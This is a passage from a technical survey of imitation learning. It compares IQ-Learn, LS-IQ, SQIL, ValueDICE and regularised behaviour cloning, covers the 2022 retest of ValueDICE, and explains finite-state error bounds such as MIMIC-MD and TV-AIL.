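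Garg and colleagues proved that the final objective is concave in $Q$, so it has a single peak and no saddle point. The objective is concave in a table of $Q$ values but not in the weights of a neural network. With continuous actions, the sum over actions in $V^*$ is also impractical to compute, so IQ-Learn trains a separate policy network to approximate $\pi_Q$. On robot tasks it therefore alternates between updating a critic and a policy, like ordinary off-policy RL.

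The start-state term can be estimated from anyone's runs, because the cancellation in step 2 works for any policy's visits. The online version uses an equal mix of demonstrations and stored rollouts. The offline version uses only demonstrations, and the objective then simplifies to

$$\max_Q\;\;\mathbb{E}_{p_E}\big[\ln\pi_Q(a\mid s)\big]-\frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]\big)^2\Big],$$

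since $Q(s,a)-V^*(s)=\ln\pi_Q(a\mid s)$. The first term is the log-likelihood that behaviour cloning maximises, and the second is a penalty on the implied reward. Offline IQ-Learn is thus behaviour cloning with a regulariser that takes account of the next state. With one thinned demonstration, it reached the expert's level on Acrobot, a small swing-up task, and came close on pole balancing.

The online version performed much better on MuJoCo than earlier methods. In the table, cloning used ten demonstrations and every other method used one.

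| Task | BC (10) | GAIL | DAC | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,345 | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,701 | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 3,730 | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,272 | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 2,057 | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

These demonstrations were complete runs of 1,000 steps, so each contained about twenty times as many state-action pairs as one of PWIL's. The Humanoid expert also scored only slightly above the 5,000 that Dadashi and colleagues associate with standing. IQ-Learn scored close to this expert, but that does not show that it can make the humanoid run from one demonstration, which PWIL did.

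On Atari games, IQ-Learn learned from images and 20 demonstrations. It scored 320 on Breakout, where the expert scored 376, and 3,025 on BeamRider, where the expert scored 4,295. It converged in about 300,000 environment steps on the main games, while GAIL and ValueDICE were still close to random after a million steps.

A small task from the same paper shows what the rollouts contribute. It lasts 100 steps and includes a state that a learner can reach by chance but the single demonstration never enters. Behaviour cloning never learned the right action there and averaged 54 out of 100. Online IQ-Learn found the action that leads back and scored 100.

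IQ-Learn's implied rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards on Hopper, compared with 0.90 for GAIL's, but only 0.67 on the game Pong. IQ-Learn's rewards also depend on how the environment behaves, so they do not transfer easily to a changed task. AIRL's original purpose was to learn rewards that could transfer in this way.

### What LS-IQ repaired

In theory, IQ-Learn penalises the implied reward only on the expert's state-action pairs. This proved unstable with continuous actions, so Garg and colleagues' code also penalised it on the learner's pairs, which their derivation did not cover. In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) worked out the effect of the added penalty.

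With the original penalty and $\alpha=1$, the best reward is $2(1-p_\pi/p_E)$. In the three-pair example this gives 1.33 at A, −4 at B and 0 at C, and the reward has no lower limit for pairs the expert almost never visits. With an equal penalty on both sets of pairs, the best reward is proportional to $(p_E-p_\pi)/(p_E+p_\pi)$. With a scale factor of 1, this gives 0.5, −0.5 and 0, and the reward stays between −1 and 1. Al-Hafez and colleagues also showed that the new objective amounts to a least-squares problem, which pulls the implied reward towards +1 on the demonstrations and −1 on the learner's data. This objective is close to SQIL's, although SQIL did not come from a distribution-matching argument.

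The fixed targets made it possible to fix several other faults, including how IQ-Learn valued the end of a run. IQ-Learn set this value to zero, the same mistake that Kostrikov and colleagues had found in adversarial methods. In a toy task where entering a forbidden area ended the run, IQ-Learn did not penalise entry enough and often failed to reach the goal. LS-IQ solved the task by directly calculating the value of the absorbing state, which the agent enters when a run ends. With a reward of −1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, a run that the learner ends early gets a final value of −100 instead of 0.

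The critic's targets could also grow without limit, so LS-IQ clips them to the possible range, here −100 to 100. On the demonstrations, each target depended on another estimate by the same critic, which left the overall level of $Q$ undetermined in endless tasks such as walking. LS-IQ sets these targets to the maximum, 100. Finally, the policy update left out the penalty on the learner's own pairs, which LS-IQ can correct with an additional critic.

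Al-Hafez and colleagues tested LS-IQ with 1, 5, 10 and 25 demonstrations, using rollouts in every case. It matched or outperformed GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn. They also found that IQ-Learn's original code had two variants and used different ones for different tasks. The variant that follows the derived objective more directly did badly on Hopper and Walker, where a fall ends the run.

Al-Hafez and colleagues found that the additional critic had little effect, even though it makes the policy update exact. Fixing the expert targets at the maximum improved performance significantly, although they could justify it only by intuition and acknowledge that it biases the critic towards the demonstrations. *RIZE* (2025) builds on the same implied reward and squared penalty, with adaptive regularisation, and other researchers have used IQ-style learning in world models. IQ-Learn's lead over simpler methods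 has been harder to reproduce, and in one set of results from 2025 IQ-Learn performed worse than plain behaviour cloning.

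## Regularised behaviour cloning and the retest of 2022

Nearly all the methods described so far outperformed behaviour cloning in the experiments that introduced them. But a cloned policy's score depends heavily on how researchers train it and on which steps of each demonstration they keep. "Regularised" cloning can also mean either constraining the policy network with weight decay, dropout or early stopping, or adding information about where actions lead, as reward-regularised classification and SQIL do.

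### Restraining the network

A typical policy network in these experiments has two hidden layers of 256 units, with more than 65,000 weights between the two layers alone. One complete demonstration of 1,000 steps supplies only 1,000 state-action pairs. The network can therefore reproduce every recorded action and still behave erratically in states that differ slightly from the recorded ones.

Weight decay adds a penalty on the size of the weights $\theta$. For a policy that outputs a single action $f_\theta(s)$, training then minimises

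$$\sum_{(s,a)}\big(f_\theta(s)-a\big)^2+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

Smaller weights generally make the action change more gradually from one state to the next. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, so the network cannot rely on any one of them. Early stopping holds back part of the data and ends training when the error on that part stops falling.

Ho and Ermon already used early stopping for the cloned policies in their GAIL experiments. Early stopping requires holding back some data, which is a significant loss when demonstrations are scarce. Of the roughly 200 state-action pairs in four thinned demonstrations, they trained on about 140 and held back about 60 to decide when to stop. The check is also imperfect because the held-back states come from the expert's runs, not the learner's. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that low error on held-back data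 does not guarantee success at the task.

### A penalty on the implied reward

None of these techniques uses the next state, although a complete demonstration records it. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, added it to a classifier that gives each action in each state a score $q(s,a)$ and picks the action with the highest score. For one recorded pair $(s,a_E)$, the classifier's loss is

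$$\max_a\big[q(s,a)+\ell(a)\big]-q(s,a_E),$$

where $\ell$ is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for any other. The loss is zero once the expert's action leads by at least 1. Scores of 1 and 0 achieve this, but so do 101 and 100, so the loss does not determine the general level of the scores in a state.

Piot and colleagues used that freedom. They interpreted the scores as long-run values, so that each transition implies a reward, as it would later in IQ-Learn:

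$$R_q=q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}q(s',a').$$

They then added the average size of $R_q$ to the loss, with a weight of 0.1, because they assumed that the true reward is zero at most steps.

Suppose the best score in a demonstrated state is 10. In an unfamiliar state, one action leads to that demonstrated state and another leads to a state whose best score is 0. With $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty pulls the scores of these two actions towards 9.9 and 0, so the policy returns to the demonstrated state. Ordinary classification would not constrain either score. The penalty has this effect only if the data includes transitions from the unfamiliar state, which the expert's runs may not contain.

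The experiments fit this account. On a simulated three-lane highway with five demonstrations and no other data, the classifier did better with the penalty than without it. On 100 randomly generated tasks, the improvement was slight. Piot and colleagues then added 100 runs of 10 steps each by a policy that acted at random, and the improvement became large in both settings. These 1,000 environment steps were all taken before training began.

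The tests suited the method in two ways. The random tasks gave a reward in only a tenth of their states, which fits the assumption behind the penalty. The evaluation also started from states drawn uniformly from the whole task, and many of these would not appear in a small set of demonstrations.

### SQIL, with rewards of one and zero

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, turned a similar penalty into a very simple algorithm (the name stands for soft Q imitation learning):

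1. Put the demonstrations in a replay buffer and give every transition a reward of 1.
2. Run the current policy and store its transitions with a reward of 0, whatever it did.
3. Train a $Q$ function by off-policy RL on batches drawn half from the demonstrations and half from the learner's runs, and go back to step 2.

The rewards are fixed, so there is no discriminator to train. An action that leads back to a demonstrated state receives no reward itself, but it has a high $Q$ because the next state has a high value.

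To see why this amounts to regularised cloning, write the policy as in IQ-Learn, with $\ln\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ and $V(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. Ignore discounting, and let $x_t=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})$ be the reward that $Q$ implies at step $t$. Cloning's loss on one demonstration is then

$$-\sum_t\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)=\sum_t\big[V(s_t)-Q(s_t,a_t)\big]=V(s_0)-\sum_t x_t ,$$

because the values of all the states between the first and the last cancel, and the value after the run ends is zero. Now add a penalty of $\tfrac12x_t^2$ at each step, which pulls the implied reward towards 0. Since $-x+\tfrac12x^2=\tfrac12(x-1)^2-\tfrac12$, the total is

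$$V(s_0)+\tfrac12\sum_t(x_t-1)^2+\text{constant}.$$

Cloning with a penalty that pulls the implied reward towards 0 is therefore the same as fitting that reward to 1 on the demonstrations. The learner's own transitions have only the penalty, so their target stays at 0. The squared terms are Bellman errors, the differences between $Q(s,a)$ and the reward plus the value of the next state. SQIL minimises these squared errors and drops $V(s_0)$.

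The penalty matters because cloning alone cannot determine the level of $Q$ in each state. Adding any function of the state to $Q$ leaves the policy and its likelihood unchanged, as Kang shows for IQ-Learn, whose objective contains the same likelihood term. Only the penalty on the implied reward connects the level in one state to the level in the next.

Reddy and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a game in which a craft has to land on a target, to demonstrate that SQIL needs rollouts. They trained each method twice, once from the starting position used in the demonstrations and once from a position the demonstrations never visited. The table gives the best success rate over 100 consecutive runs.

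| Method | Demonstrated start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| GAIL | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| SQIL | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| SQIL without rollouts | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| SQIL with rollouts of a random policy | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| SQIL ignoring the next state ($\gamma=0$) | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Cloning plus Bellman penalty, keeping $V(s_0)$ | 0.89 | 0.66 |

From the new start, SQIL without rollouts did little better than cloning. Random rollouts helped, but less than the learner's own. The comparison puts cloning at a disadvantage, since the methods with rollouts could train from the new start. From the demonstrated start, cloning did as well as any other method.

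The same pattern appeared in a car-racing game played from images. When the car started along the track, cloning scored 698 and the expert 704, while a version of GAIL scored −66. When the car started at right angles to the track, cloning fell to −45, while SQIL scored 375 and the expert 480.

As a SQIL learner improves, it fills the buffer with expert-like transitions that carry a reward of 0. This lowers the effective reward for imitating the expert, by up to half with the usual equal mix of demonstrations and the learner's own experience. Reddy and colleagues found no harm from this as long as training stopped once the Bellman error settled. They had no proof that SQIL matches the expert's occupancy measure, even with unlimited demonstrations.

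### How ValueDICE removed rollouts from the objective

Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, aimed to keep the adversarial objective and lose its need for fresh rollouts. Their method, ValueDICE, starts from the reverse KL divergence that AIRL minimises and rewrites it as

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,p_E)=\min_x\;\ln\mathbb{E}_{p_E}\big[e^{x(s,a)}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{p_\pi}\big[x(s,a)\big].$$

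Up to a constant, the best $x$ is $\ln(p_\pi/p_E)$, which is AIRL's reward with the sign reversed. In the three-pair example from the discussion of GAIL, this $x$ makes the first term 0 and the second average 0.22, which is the divergence.

The average over $p_\pi$ is the obstacle, since estimating it takes rollouts of the current policy. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced $x$ with the difference between two values of a new function $\nu$,

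$$x(s,a)=\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(s',a')\big],$$

where $a'$ is the policy's action in the next state. Averaged over the learner's visits, everything cancels except the value at the start, as in IQ-Learn. The whole problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\min_\nu\;\ln\mathbb{E}_{p_E}\Big[e^{\nu(s,a)-\gamma\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]}\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(s_0,a_0)\big].$$

Every state in this formula comes from a demonstration or from the start of a run. The function $\nu$ serves as both discriminator and critic, so no separate RL algorithm is necessary. The method is still adversarial because the policy is trained to maximise the objective and $\nu$ to minimise it.

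With one complete demonstration and rollouts allowed, ValueDICE matched or beat DAC on every MuJoCo task tested except Walker. That version drew a tenth of its data from a replay buffer. Kostrikov and colleagues also trained ValueDICE without rollouts and reported that it outperformed behaviour cloning from a single demonstration. They had given the cloned policy the same regulariser as ValueDICE's policy, so the comparison looked fair. With ten demonstrations, cloning also reached the expert's level.

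Later authors pointed out gaps in the derivation. A practical version estimates the average inside the exponential from one recorded next state. This estimate, as Chang and colleagues note, is unbiased only if transitions are deterministic. Many benchmarks meet this condition. Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, add that the logarithm biases estimates from small batches, and that the cancellation is incomplete when a run ends after $T$ steps. The leftover term is proportional to $\gamma^T$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this factor is negligible after 1,000 steps but still 0.37 after 100, so the error is largest for a learner whose runs end early because it keeps falling over.

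They also object to mixing in the replay buffer, arguing that minimising the mixed divergence does not guarantee recovery of the expert's policy. That claim is too strong for the exact optimum, since the two mixtures are equal only when learner and expert match. However, the divergence between the mixtures can be small even when the divergence between learner and expert is larger.

### The retest

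In 2022, Li and colleagues asked why ValueDICE had an advantage over cloning. This advantage was puzzling because worst-case lower bounds for finite state spaces implied that no offline method could do much better than cloning on every task.

The 2022 retest first showed that ValueDICE's offline objective can reduce to cloning. With $\gamma=0$, a setting that still beat the original cloning baseline in the retest's experiments, the objective compares $\nu$ at the expert's recorded action with the average $\nu$ over the policy's actions in the same state. If the policy gives any probability to another action, the opponent can raise $\nu$ for that action without limit and drive the objective down. The policy can avoid this only by copying the expert in every recorded state, as cloning does.

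Li and colleagues expected the same result for $\gamma>0$ but could not prove it. They did prove it for a related method that minimises the summed absolute difference between the two occupancy measures, assuming a finite state space and a single demonstration. This makes the equivalence plausible for ValueDICE as people use it in practice, but does not establish it.

The remaining difference in scores appeared to come from overfitting. The learning curves showed that a cloned policy often performed well early in training and then got worse. With a small amount of weight decay and one complete demonstration, cloning matched ValueDICE and came close to the expert without any environment steps. ValueDICE also depended on regularisation, and performed poorly without its orthogonal regulariser, which keeps a layer's weight vectors close to perpendicular.

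Li and colleagues changed the network as well as the weight decay. The 2019 baseline used the same hidden layers to predict an average action and the spread around it. They found that this sharing badly hurt cloning, and instead trained a network to output only the action, using squared error. Kostrikov and colleagues had reasonably tried to make the comparison fair by giving both methods the same regulariser and type of policy, but the shared design suited ValueDICE better than it suited cloning.

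In the last experiment, Li and colleagues allowed rollouts again but gave ValueDICE and DAC only every 20th transition from ten demonstrations. DAC still worked, but ValueDICE failed. With complete demonstrations, ValueDICE had learned about as well offline as online, which suggests that it had succeeded because it resembled cloning, not because it used rollouts.

Li and colleagues blame the failure mainly on optimisation. DAC computes its critic's targets with a target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic that keeps the targets from shifting too quickly. ValueDICE has no target network. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) identifies another problem in related methods, which ValueDICE's formula shares. In a complete demonstration, each next state is also the current state of the following transition, so raising $\nu$ there lowers one term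 and raises another. After thinning, the next state usually appears only once, with a minus sign. If $\nu$ were a table of values, the opponent could lower the objective without limit by raising $\nu$ in that state, whatever the policy did. ValueDICE's gradient penalty restrains this effect, so the problem may have contributed to the failure, but this is unproven.

### Why a complete demonstration can be enough

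An example task has 100 states in a row and two buttons in each. One button moves the agent to the next state and earns a reward of 1, and the other ends the run. The correct button varies from state to state without a pattern. Every run starts in state 0, and a given button in a given state always has the same result.

A complete demonstration shows the correct button in all 100 states. A learner that memorises the demonstration can replay it and score 100. Errors don't compound because the learner never makes one.

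If only every 20th step is kept, the learner knows the correct button in states 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 and has to guess in the other 95. It gets through state 0, then has an even chance of failing at each step, and scores about 2 on average. Nine more demonstrations would not help if they were thinned at the same steps, because every run of the expert is identical. If each of the ten were thinned from a random starting point, any given state would still be missing from all of them with probability $0.95^{10}$, about 60%.

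A learner with access to the environment can find the 95 missing labels itself. Because the expert's runs last 100 steps, a run that ends early means the learner pressed the wrong button, and it can press the other one next time. It would fail about 48 times on average, and those failed runs would take some 2,400 environment steps. Every mistake is obvious in this task, and real tasks with continuous actions and less obvious mistakes take far more steps.

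Replaying a demonstration stops working when the environment is random. If a gust had a 1% chance of pushing the agent off the recorded path at each step, only 37% of runs would still be on it after about 100 steps. Many different starting states would have a similar effect, because one demonstration covers only one of them.

MuJoCo's walking tasks are close to the favourable case. Li and colleagues note that the tasks' transitions are almost deterministic and that runs start within a small range of states. Because the states are continuous, the policy cannot replay a recorded run exactly and has to choose sensible actions in states slightly off the recorded path. A network that overfits fails at this, which would explain why weight decay made such a difference.

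### What remains of GAIL's advantage

Ho and Ermon thinned their demonstrations, so their cloning baseline learned from data with gaps. Given the same 200 scattered pairs, GAIL often matched the expert and cloning did not. That result stands, but it does not support the common conclusion that cloning needs many demonstrations on these tasks. Someone who records a demonstration normally has all of it, and one complete run contains five times as many pairs as Ho and Ermon's four thinned ones combined, with no gaps. Such a user can replace GAIL with regularised cloning, which needs no environment steps, while GAIL needs 25 million.

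Thinning does not explain every poor cloning score. Garg and colleagues trained their cloned policies on ten complete demonstrations and reached only 38% of the expert's score on Hopper, although Kostrikov and colleagues found that ten were enough for cloning to match the expert. Differences in training are the most likely explanation, so any single cloning baseline is weak evidence about the method.

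GAIL keeps its advantage where the demonstrations have gaps, or where the learner starts in unfamiliar states and can practise there. On Lunar Lander from the new start, GAIL succeeded 67% of the time, while cloning succeeded 7% of the time. Li and colleagues did not test tasks with substantial randomness or widely varying starts, and recommended that future benchmarks include both.

Some later readings go beyond the evidence. Kang takes the 2022 paper to show that architecture and regularisation can entirely account for ValueDICE's improvement over a strong cloned policy. That fits the offline tests with one complete demonstration, but Li and colleagues wrote that their results do not make ValueDICE weaker than cloning, and that its ideas remain valuable. Other methods build directly on cloning, such as coherent soft imitation, which derives its reward from a cloned policy.

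Regularisation cannot teach a policy to recover from states that are rare in its demonstrations. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table-top game in which a player moves a peg to strike a ball, provides a recent example. A policy cloned from 80,000 steps of human play, with weight decay and a bonus for varied actions, learned to follow the ball. But once a collision pushed the peg into a region that people rarely visited, the policy could not recover, and the peg drifted to the wall.

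As the synthetic demonstrations grew from 80,000 to 5 million steps, the policy's contact with the ball improved, but its results stayed about 0.015 goals per game below the expert's. This shortfall is small, roughly one goal in 67 games, and the opponent's effect has not yet been separated out. Still, overfitting is an unlikely cause at 5 million steps, and weight decay cannot supply the missing recoveries.

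## The theory of few demonstrations in finite state spaces, 2020 to 2022

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, proved the lower bounds that made ValueDICE's lead over cloning so puzzling. They asked how small an imitation gap any method can guarantee from $N$ demonstrations when the task has a finite set $S$ of $|S|$ states. In their setting, nothing learned in one state carries over to another, so there is no network to regularise. The expert may also act differently at each step, so seeing its action in a state at step 5 doesn't help predict its action in the same state at step 6. These assumptions put cloning at a disadvantage, but they isolate the error caused by states missing from the demonstrations.

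### What cloning can guarantee

If an expert always chooses the same action in a given state at a given step, one record of that state at that step is enough to copy the expert there. A cloned policy can therefore go wrong only in states that appear in none of the $N$ demonstrations at that step.

If the expert reaches a state at some step with probability $p$, the demonstrations all miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$. The state therefore adds at most $p(1-p)^N$ to the expected error rate. Common states add little because the demonstrations almost never miss them, and very rare states add little because they hardly ever come up. The worst case is $p=1/(N+1)$, where the product is just under $0.37/N$. Adding up over the states gives an error rate of at most $0.37\,|S|/N$, and the classical $H^2\varepsilon$ bound turns this into

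$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{BC}})\;\lesssim\;\frac{|S|H^2}{N},$$

where $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The number of actions does not appear. If the expert acts at random, the bound grows only by a factor of $\log N$, provided that the learner copies the recorded frequencies of the actions, as cloning with the log loss does in this setting.

No offline method can improve on this rate in the worst case. To prove it, Rajaraman and colleagues built a task with one common state, many rare states that each come up with probability $1/(N+1)$, and one dead end. The expert's action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a fresh random draw from the common and rare states. Any other action leads to the dead end, which gives no reward and has no exit. Each rare state has about a 37% chance of being absent from the demonstrations at any given step, in which case the learner can only guess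 the expert's action. If it guesses wrong, it gets no reward for the rest of the run.

Expert queries do not help in this task either. Suppose the learner can query the expert during $N$ runs instead of receiving $N$ recordings. As soon as it departs from the expert's answer, it enters the dead end, where further queries are useless. The best it can do is follow every answer, which gives it $N$ ordinary demonstrations. DAgger therefore can't beat cloning in the worst case, as one might expect from its own bound.

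Ross and Bagnell's 2010 lower bound showed that a policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ can lose $H^2\varepsilon$, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that, in the example used to show this, a cloned policy performs as well as the expert after one demonstration.

### MIMIC-MD and known dynamics

The dead-end task is only hard for a learner that doesn't know where its actions lead. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore also studied learners that know the environment's transition probabilities exactly, as the owner of a perfect simulator would. For this case they designed MIMIC-MD, which copies the expert where it can and matches frequencies elsewhere (MD stands for "minimum distance"):

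1. Split the demonstrations at random into two halves.
2. Consider only policies that copy the expert's action in every state recorded in the first half.
3. In the second half, find the runs that enter a state missing from the first half. From that point on, count how often they visit each state-action pair at each step.
4. Calculate the same frequencies for each candidate policy from the known dynamics, and choose the policy with the smallest total difference.

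Runs that stay within the recorded states look the same for the expert and for every candidate, so they cancel out of the comparison. Only runs that leave those states affect it, and they make up roughly $|S|H/N$ of all runs.

The gain comes from the size of that share. When one estimates $|S|$ frequencies that add up to $q$ from $N$ runs, the errors add up to roughly $\sqrt{|S|q/N}$. A method that matches the whole occupancy measure has $q=1$ at every step, so its error over a run is about $H\sqrt{|S|/N}$. MIMIC-MD has $q=|S|H/N$, which gives

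$$H\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{N}\cdot\frac{|S|H}{N}}=\frac{|S|H^{3/2}}{N}.$$

MIMIC-MD's bound is smaller than cloning's by a factor of $\sqrt H$, so for runs of 100 steps it needs about a tenth as many demonstrations as cloning for the same guarantee. When demonstrations are so scarce that nearly every run leaves the recorded states, the bound becomes $H\sqrt{|S|/N}$.

In 2020, it was still possible that another method could do better, since the proven lower limit with known dynamics was $|S|H/N$. Rajaraman and co-authors ruled out most of that possible improvement in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021). With three or more states, no method can guarantee a gap to the expert below order $H^{3/2}/N$, so the dependence on the horizon cannot be improved unless one assumes that the expert is optimal. For tasks with three states and a reward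 only at the last step, that assumption reduces the gap to order $1/N$, regardless of the horizon.

MIMIC-MD is more useful for proving bounds than as a practical algorithm. Step 4 minimises a function that multiplies together up to $H$ of the policy's probabilities, and doing this exactly is generally intractable. The bound still holds with an approximate solution or an approximate model of the environment, but each approximation adds error to it.

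### Moment matching and the linear bound

GAIL and related methods match the expert's whole distribution of states and actions, without a separate copying step first. This gives them an error bound that is linear in the horizon, while the bound for behavioral cloning is quadratic. Xu, Li and Yu proved this for GAIL in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020), with the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $H$.

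*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to most of the field. A moment here is the average of some function over the state-action pairs in a run, much like one of Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations. Methods differ in which functions they compare and in whether they compare them in the expert's states or the learner's, and these choices determine how much reward they can lose relative to the expert. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is the average mismatch per step that remains after training, and $u$ is the reward lost to a single mistake if the expert takes over afterwards.

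| What the learner matches | Rollouts | Expert queries | Worst-case gap | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards along whole runs | yes | no | $\varepsilon H$ | GAIL |
| Long-run values of actions, in the expert's states | no | no | $\varepsilon H^2$ | BC, ValueDICE |
| Long-run values of actions, in the learner's states | yes | yes | $\varepsilon uH$ | DAgger |

ValueDICE sits beside cloning here, a year before the retest showed how alike they were.

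An example with a cliff shows where the extra factor of $H$ comes from. Suppose that a run lasts 1,000 steps, that a wrong first step takes the learner over the cliff and forfeits the entire reward of 1,000, and that training leaves an average mismatch of $\varepsilon=0.0001$ per step. If a method compares whole runs, the fall counts as a mismatch at all 1,000 steps, so this $\varepsilon$ allows a wrong first step with probability 0.0001, for an average loss of 0.1. If a method compares only actions in the expert's states, the same mistake counts at just one of the 1,000 steps, so the same $\varepsilon$ allows a wrong first step with probability 0.1, for an average loss of 100.

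The linear bound holds, but the same $\varepsilon$ is a much stricter requirement on the policy when the learner matches whole runs. Meeting it can also take more computation. Swamy and colleagues describe a tree-shaped task in which every action leads to a new state. With 2 actions and 20 steps, matching whole runs means searching about a million paths, while matching actions in given states means making 20 separate choices between two options.

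The other part is data, which is why the argument does not settle which method needs fewer demonstrations. Both papers compare the methods at a given $\varepsilon$, as if the expert's frequencies were known. With $N$ demonstrations, the learner can only estimate them. Cloning's error rate shrinks like $|S|/N$, so doubling the demonstrations halves it, but the error in an estimated occupancy measure shrinks like $\sqrt{|S|/N}$, so halving it takes four times as many. Xu, Li and Yu found the same square root in their finite-data bound for GAIL and warned against reading the linear dependence as proof that GAIL is better overall.

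Substituting the finite-data errors into the two bounds gives $|S|H^2/N$ for cloning and $H\sqrt{|S|/N}$ for occupancy matching. The cloning bound shrinks faster as $N$ grows, while the occupancy matching bound grows more slowly with $H$. But the occupancy matching bound is useless when $N$ is smaller than $|S|$, the regime in which GAIL did so well in experiments, because it then exceeds $H$, the largest possible gap.

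### How later steps fill in missing actions

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, found a class of tasks where matching works with hardly any demonstrations. They analysed TV-AIL, an adversarial method based on the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It looks for the policy that minimises

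$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}\big|d_h^{\pi}(s,a)-\hat d_h^{E}(s,a)\big| ,$$

where $d_h^\pi$ is how often the policy visits a pair at step $h$ and $\hat d_h^E$ is how often the demonstrations do. The opponent in this contest gives each pair a reward between −1 and 1, and the sum is the widest margin it can find.

The tasks have good states and bad states. In a good state, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and may lead to any other good state. Any other action earns nothing and leads to a bad state, from which the agent can never return to a good one. Xu and colleagues had in mind robots that fall and Atari games in which one wrong move ends the game.

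A three-step task with two good states, P and Q, and one bad state shows the mechanism. Each run starts in P or Q with equal probability, and after the expert's action the next state is again P or Q with equal probability. The learner has two demonstrations, one passing through P, P, Q and the other through P, Q, P. Neither starts in Q, so the learner has no record of the expert's action there at step 1.

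Let $x$ be the probability that the learner picks the expert's action in Q at step 1, and suppose that it copies the expert everywhere else. The mismatch at step 1 is 1 for every $x$, because the learner starts in Q half the time and no demonstration starts there, so both actions in Q add equally to the mismatch. At step 2 the learner is in the bad state, which the expert never visits, with probability $0.5(1-x)$, and its total probability of being in P or Q is too low by the same amount. The mismatch is therefore $1-x$ at step 2, and it is the same at step 3.

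| $x$ | Mismatch at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total | Imitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The total mismatch is $3-2x$, which is smallest at $x=1$. The learner therefore finds the right action in a state that was not demonstrated at that step, because the other action would lead to a state the expert never visits. Cloning has no basis for choosing between the two actions. If it guesses, $x$ is 0.5 and it loses a quarter of the return. A longer run strengthens the signal, since every further step adds another $1-x$ to the mismatch.

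Xu and colleagues proved that this happens throughout the class. With even one demonstration, TV-AIL chooses the expert's action in every good state at every step except the last. The last step has no later steps to guide it, but a mistake there costs at most 1. The resulting gap is of order

$$\min\Big(1,\sqrt{|S|/N}\Big),$$

whatever the horizon. The proof needs an exact minimum. They also covered approximate solutions, whose extra error depends on how well the policy keeps the good states within reach.

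The numerical test used 19 good states, 1 bad state, 2 actions and a single demonstration. TV-AIL's gap was 0.69 for runs of 100 steps and 0.71 for runs of 2,000. At 1,000 steps, cloning's gap was 998.87 out of a possible 1,000. The total error in the estimated frequencies was about 1,895 out of a possible 2,000, so an analysis that bounds the gap by the estimation error would have predicted failure for TV-AIL too.

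Cloning's score in this test depends heavily on the requirement that the learner use a separate policy for each step. One demonstration records only one good state per step, so the learner has to guess the action in the other 18 good states at that step. But the right action in each state is the same at every step, and over 1,000 steps the expert visits each good state about 50 times. A cloned policy shared across all steps, like those in the MuJoCo experiments, would almost certainly have learned the right action in every good state.

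The paper's Hopper results are also weaker evidence than they seem. With one demonstration and 1,000 steps, TV-AIL's gap was 33 and cloning's was 2,543. But when the same four researchers retested ValueDICE, regularised cloning came close to the expert with one complete demonstration. Hopper resembles the class in that a fall ends the episode, but the proof also assumes that the expert's action can lead to any good state, and Hopper is almost deterministic.

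### Where matching does worse than copying

In the opposite class from the same paper, the steps are not connected. The agent stays in its starting state for the whole run, whatever it does, and only the expert's action earns a reward. A wrong action doesn't change any later state, so later steps can't reveal the mistake, and the problem splits into $H$ separate ones, one for each step.

TV-AIL can then choose wrong actions even in states that the demonstrations cover. Suppose a one-step task starts in state P or Q with equal probability, and that 4 of 10 demonstrations start in P and 6 in Q. The learner is in P half the time, but the expert's action in P has a frequency of only 0.4 in the demonstrations. If the learner copies the expert perfectly, its frequency for the expert's action is 0.1 too high in P and 0.1 too low in Q, a total mismatch of 0.2. If it instead takes the wrong action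 in P one time in five, its frequency for the right action there drops to 0.4, matching the data, but the wrong action appears with frequency 0.1. The total mismatch is still 0.2, so TV-AIL scores the two policies equally, although the second loses 0.1 per step. Cloning copies the recorded action in both states and loses nothing.

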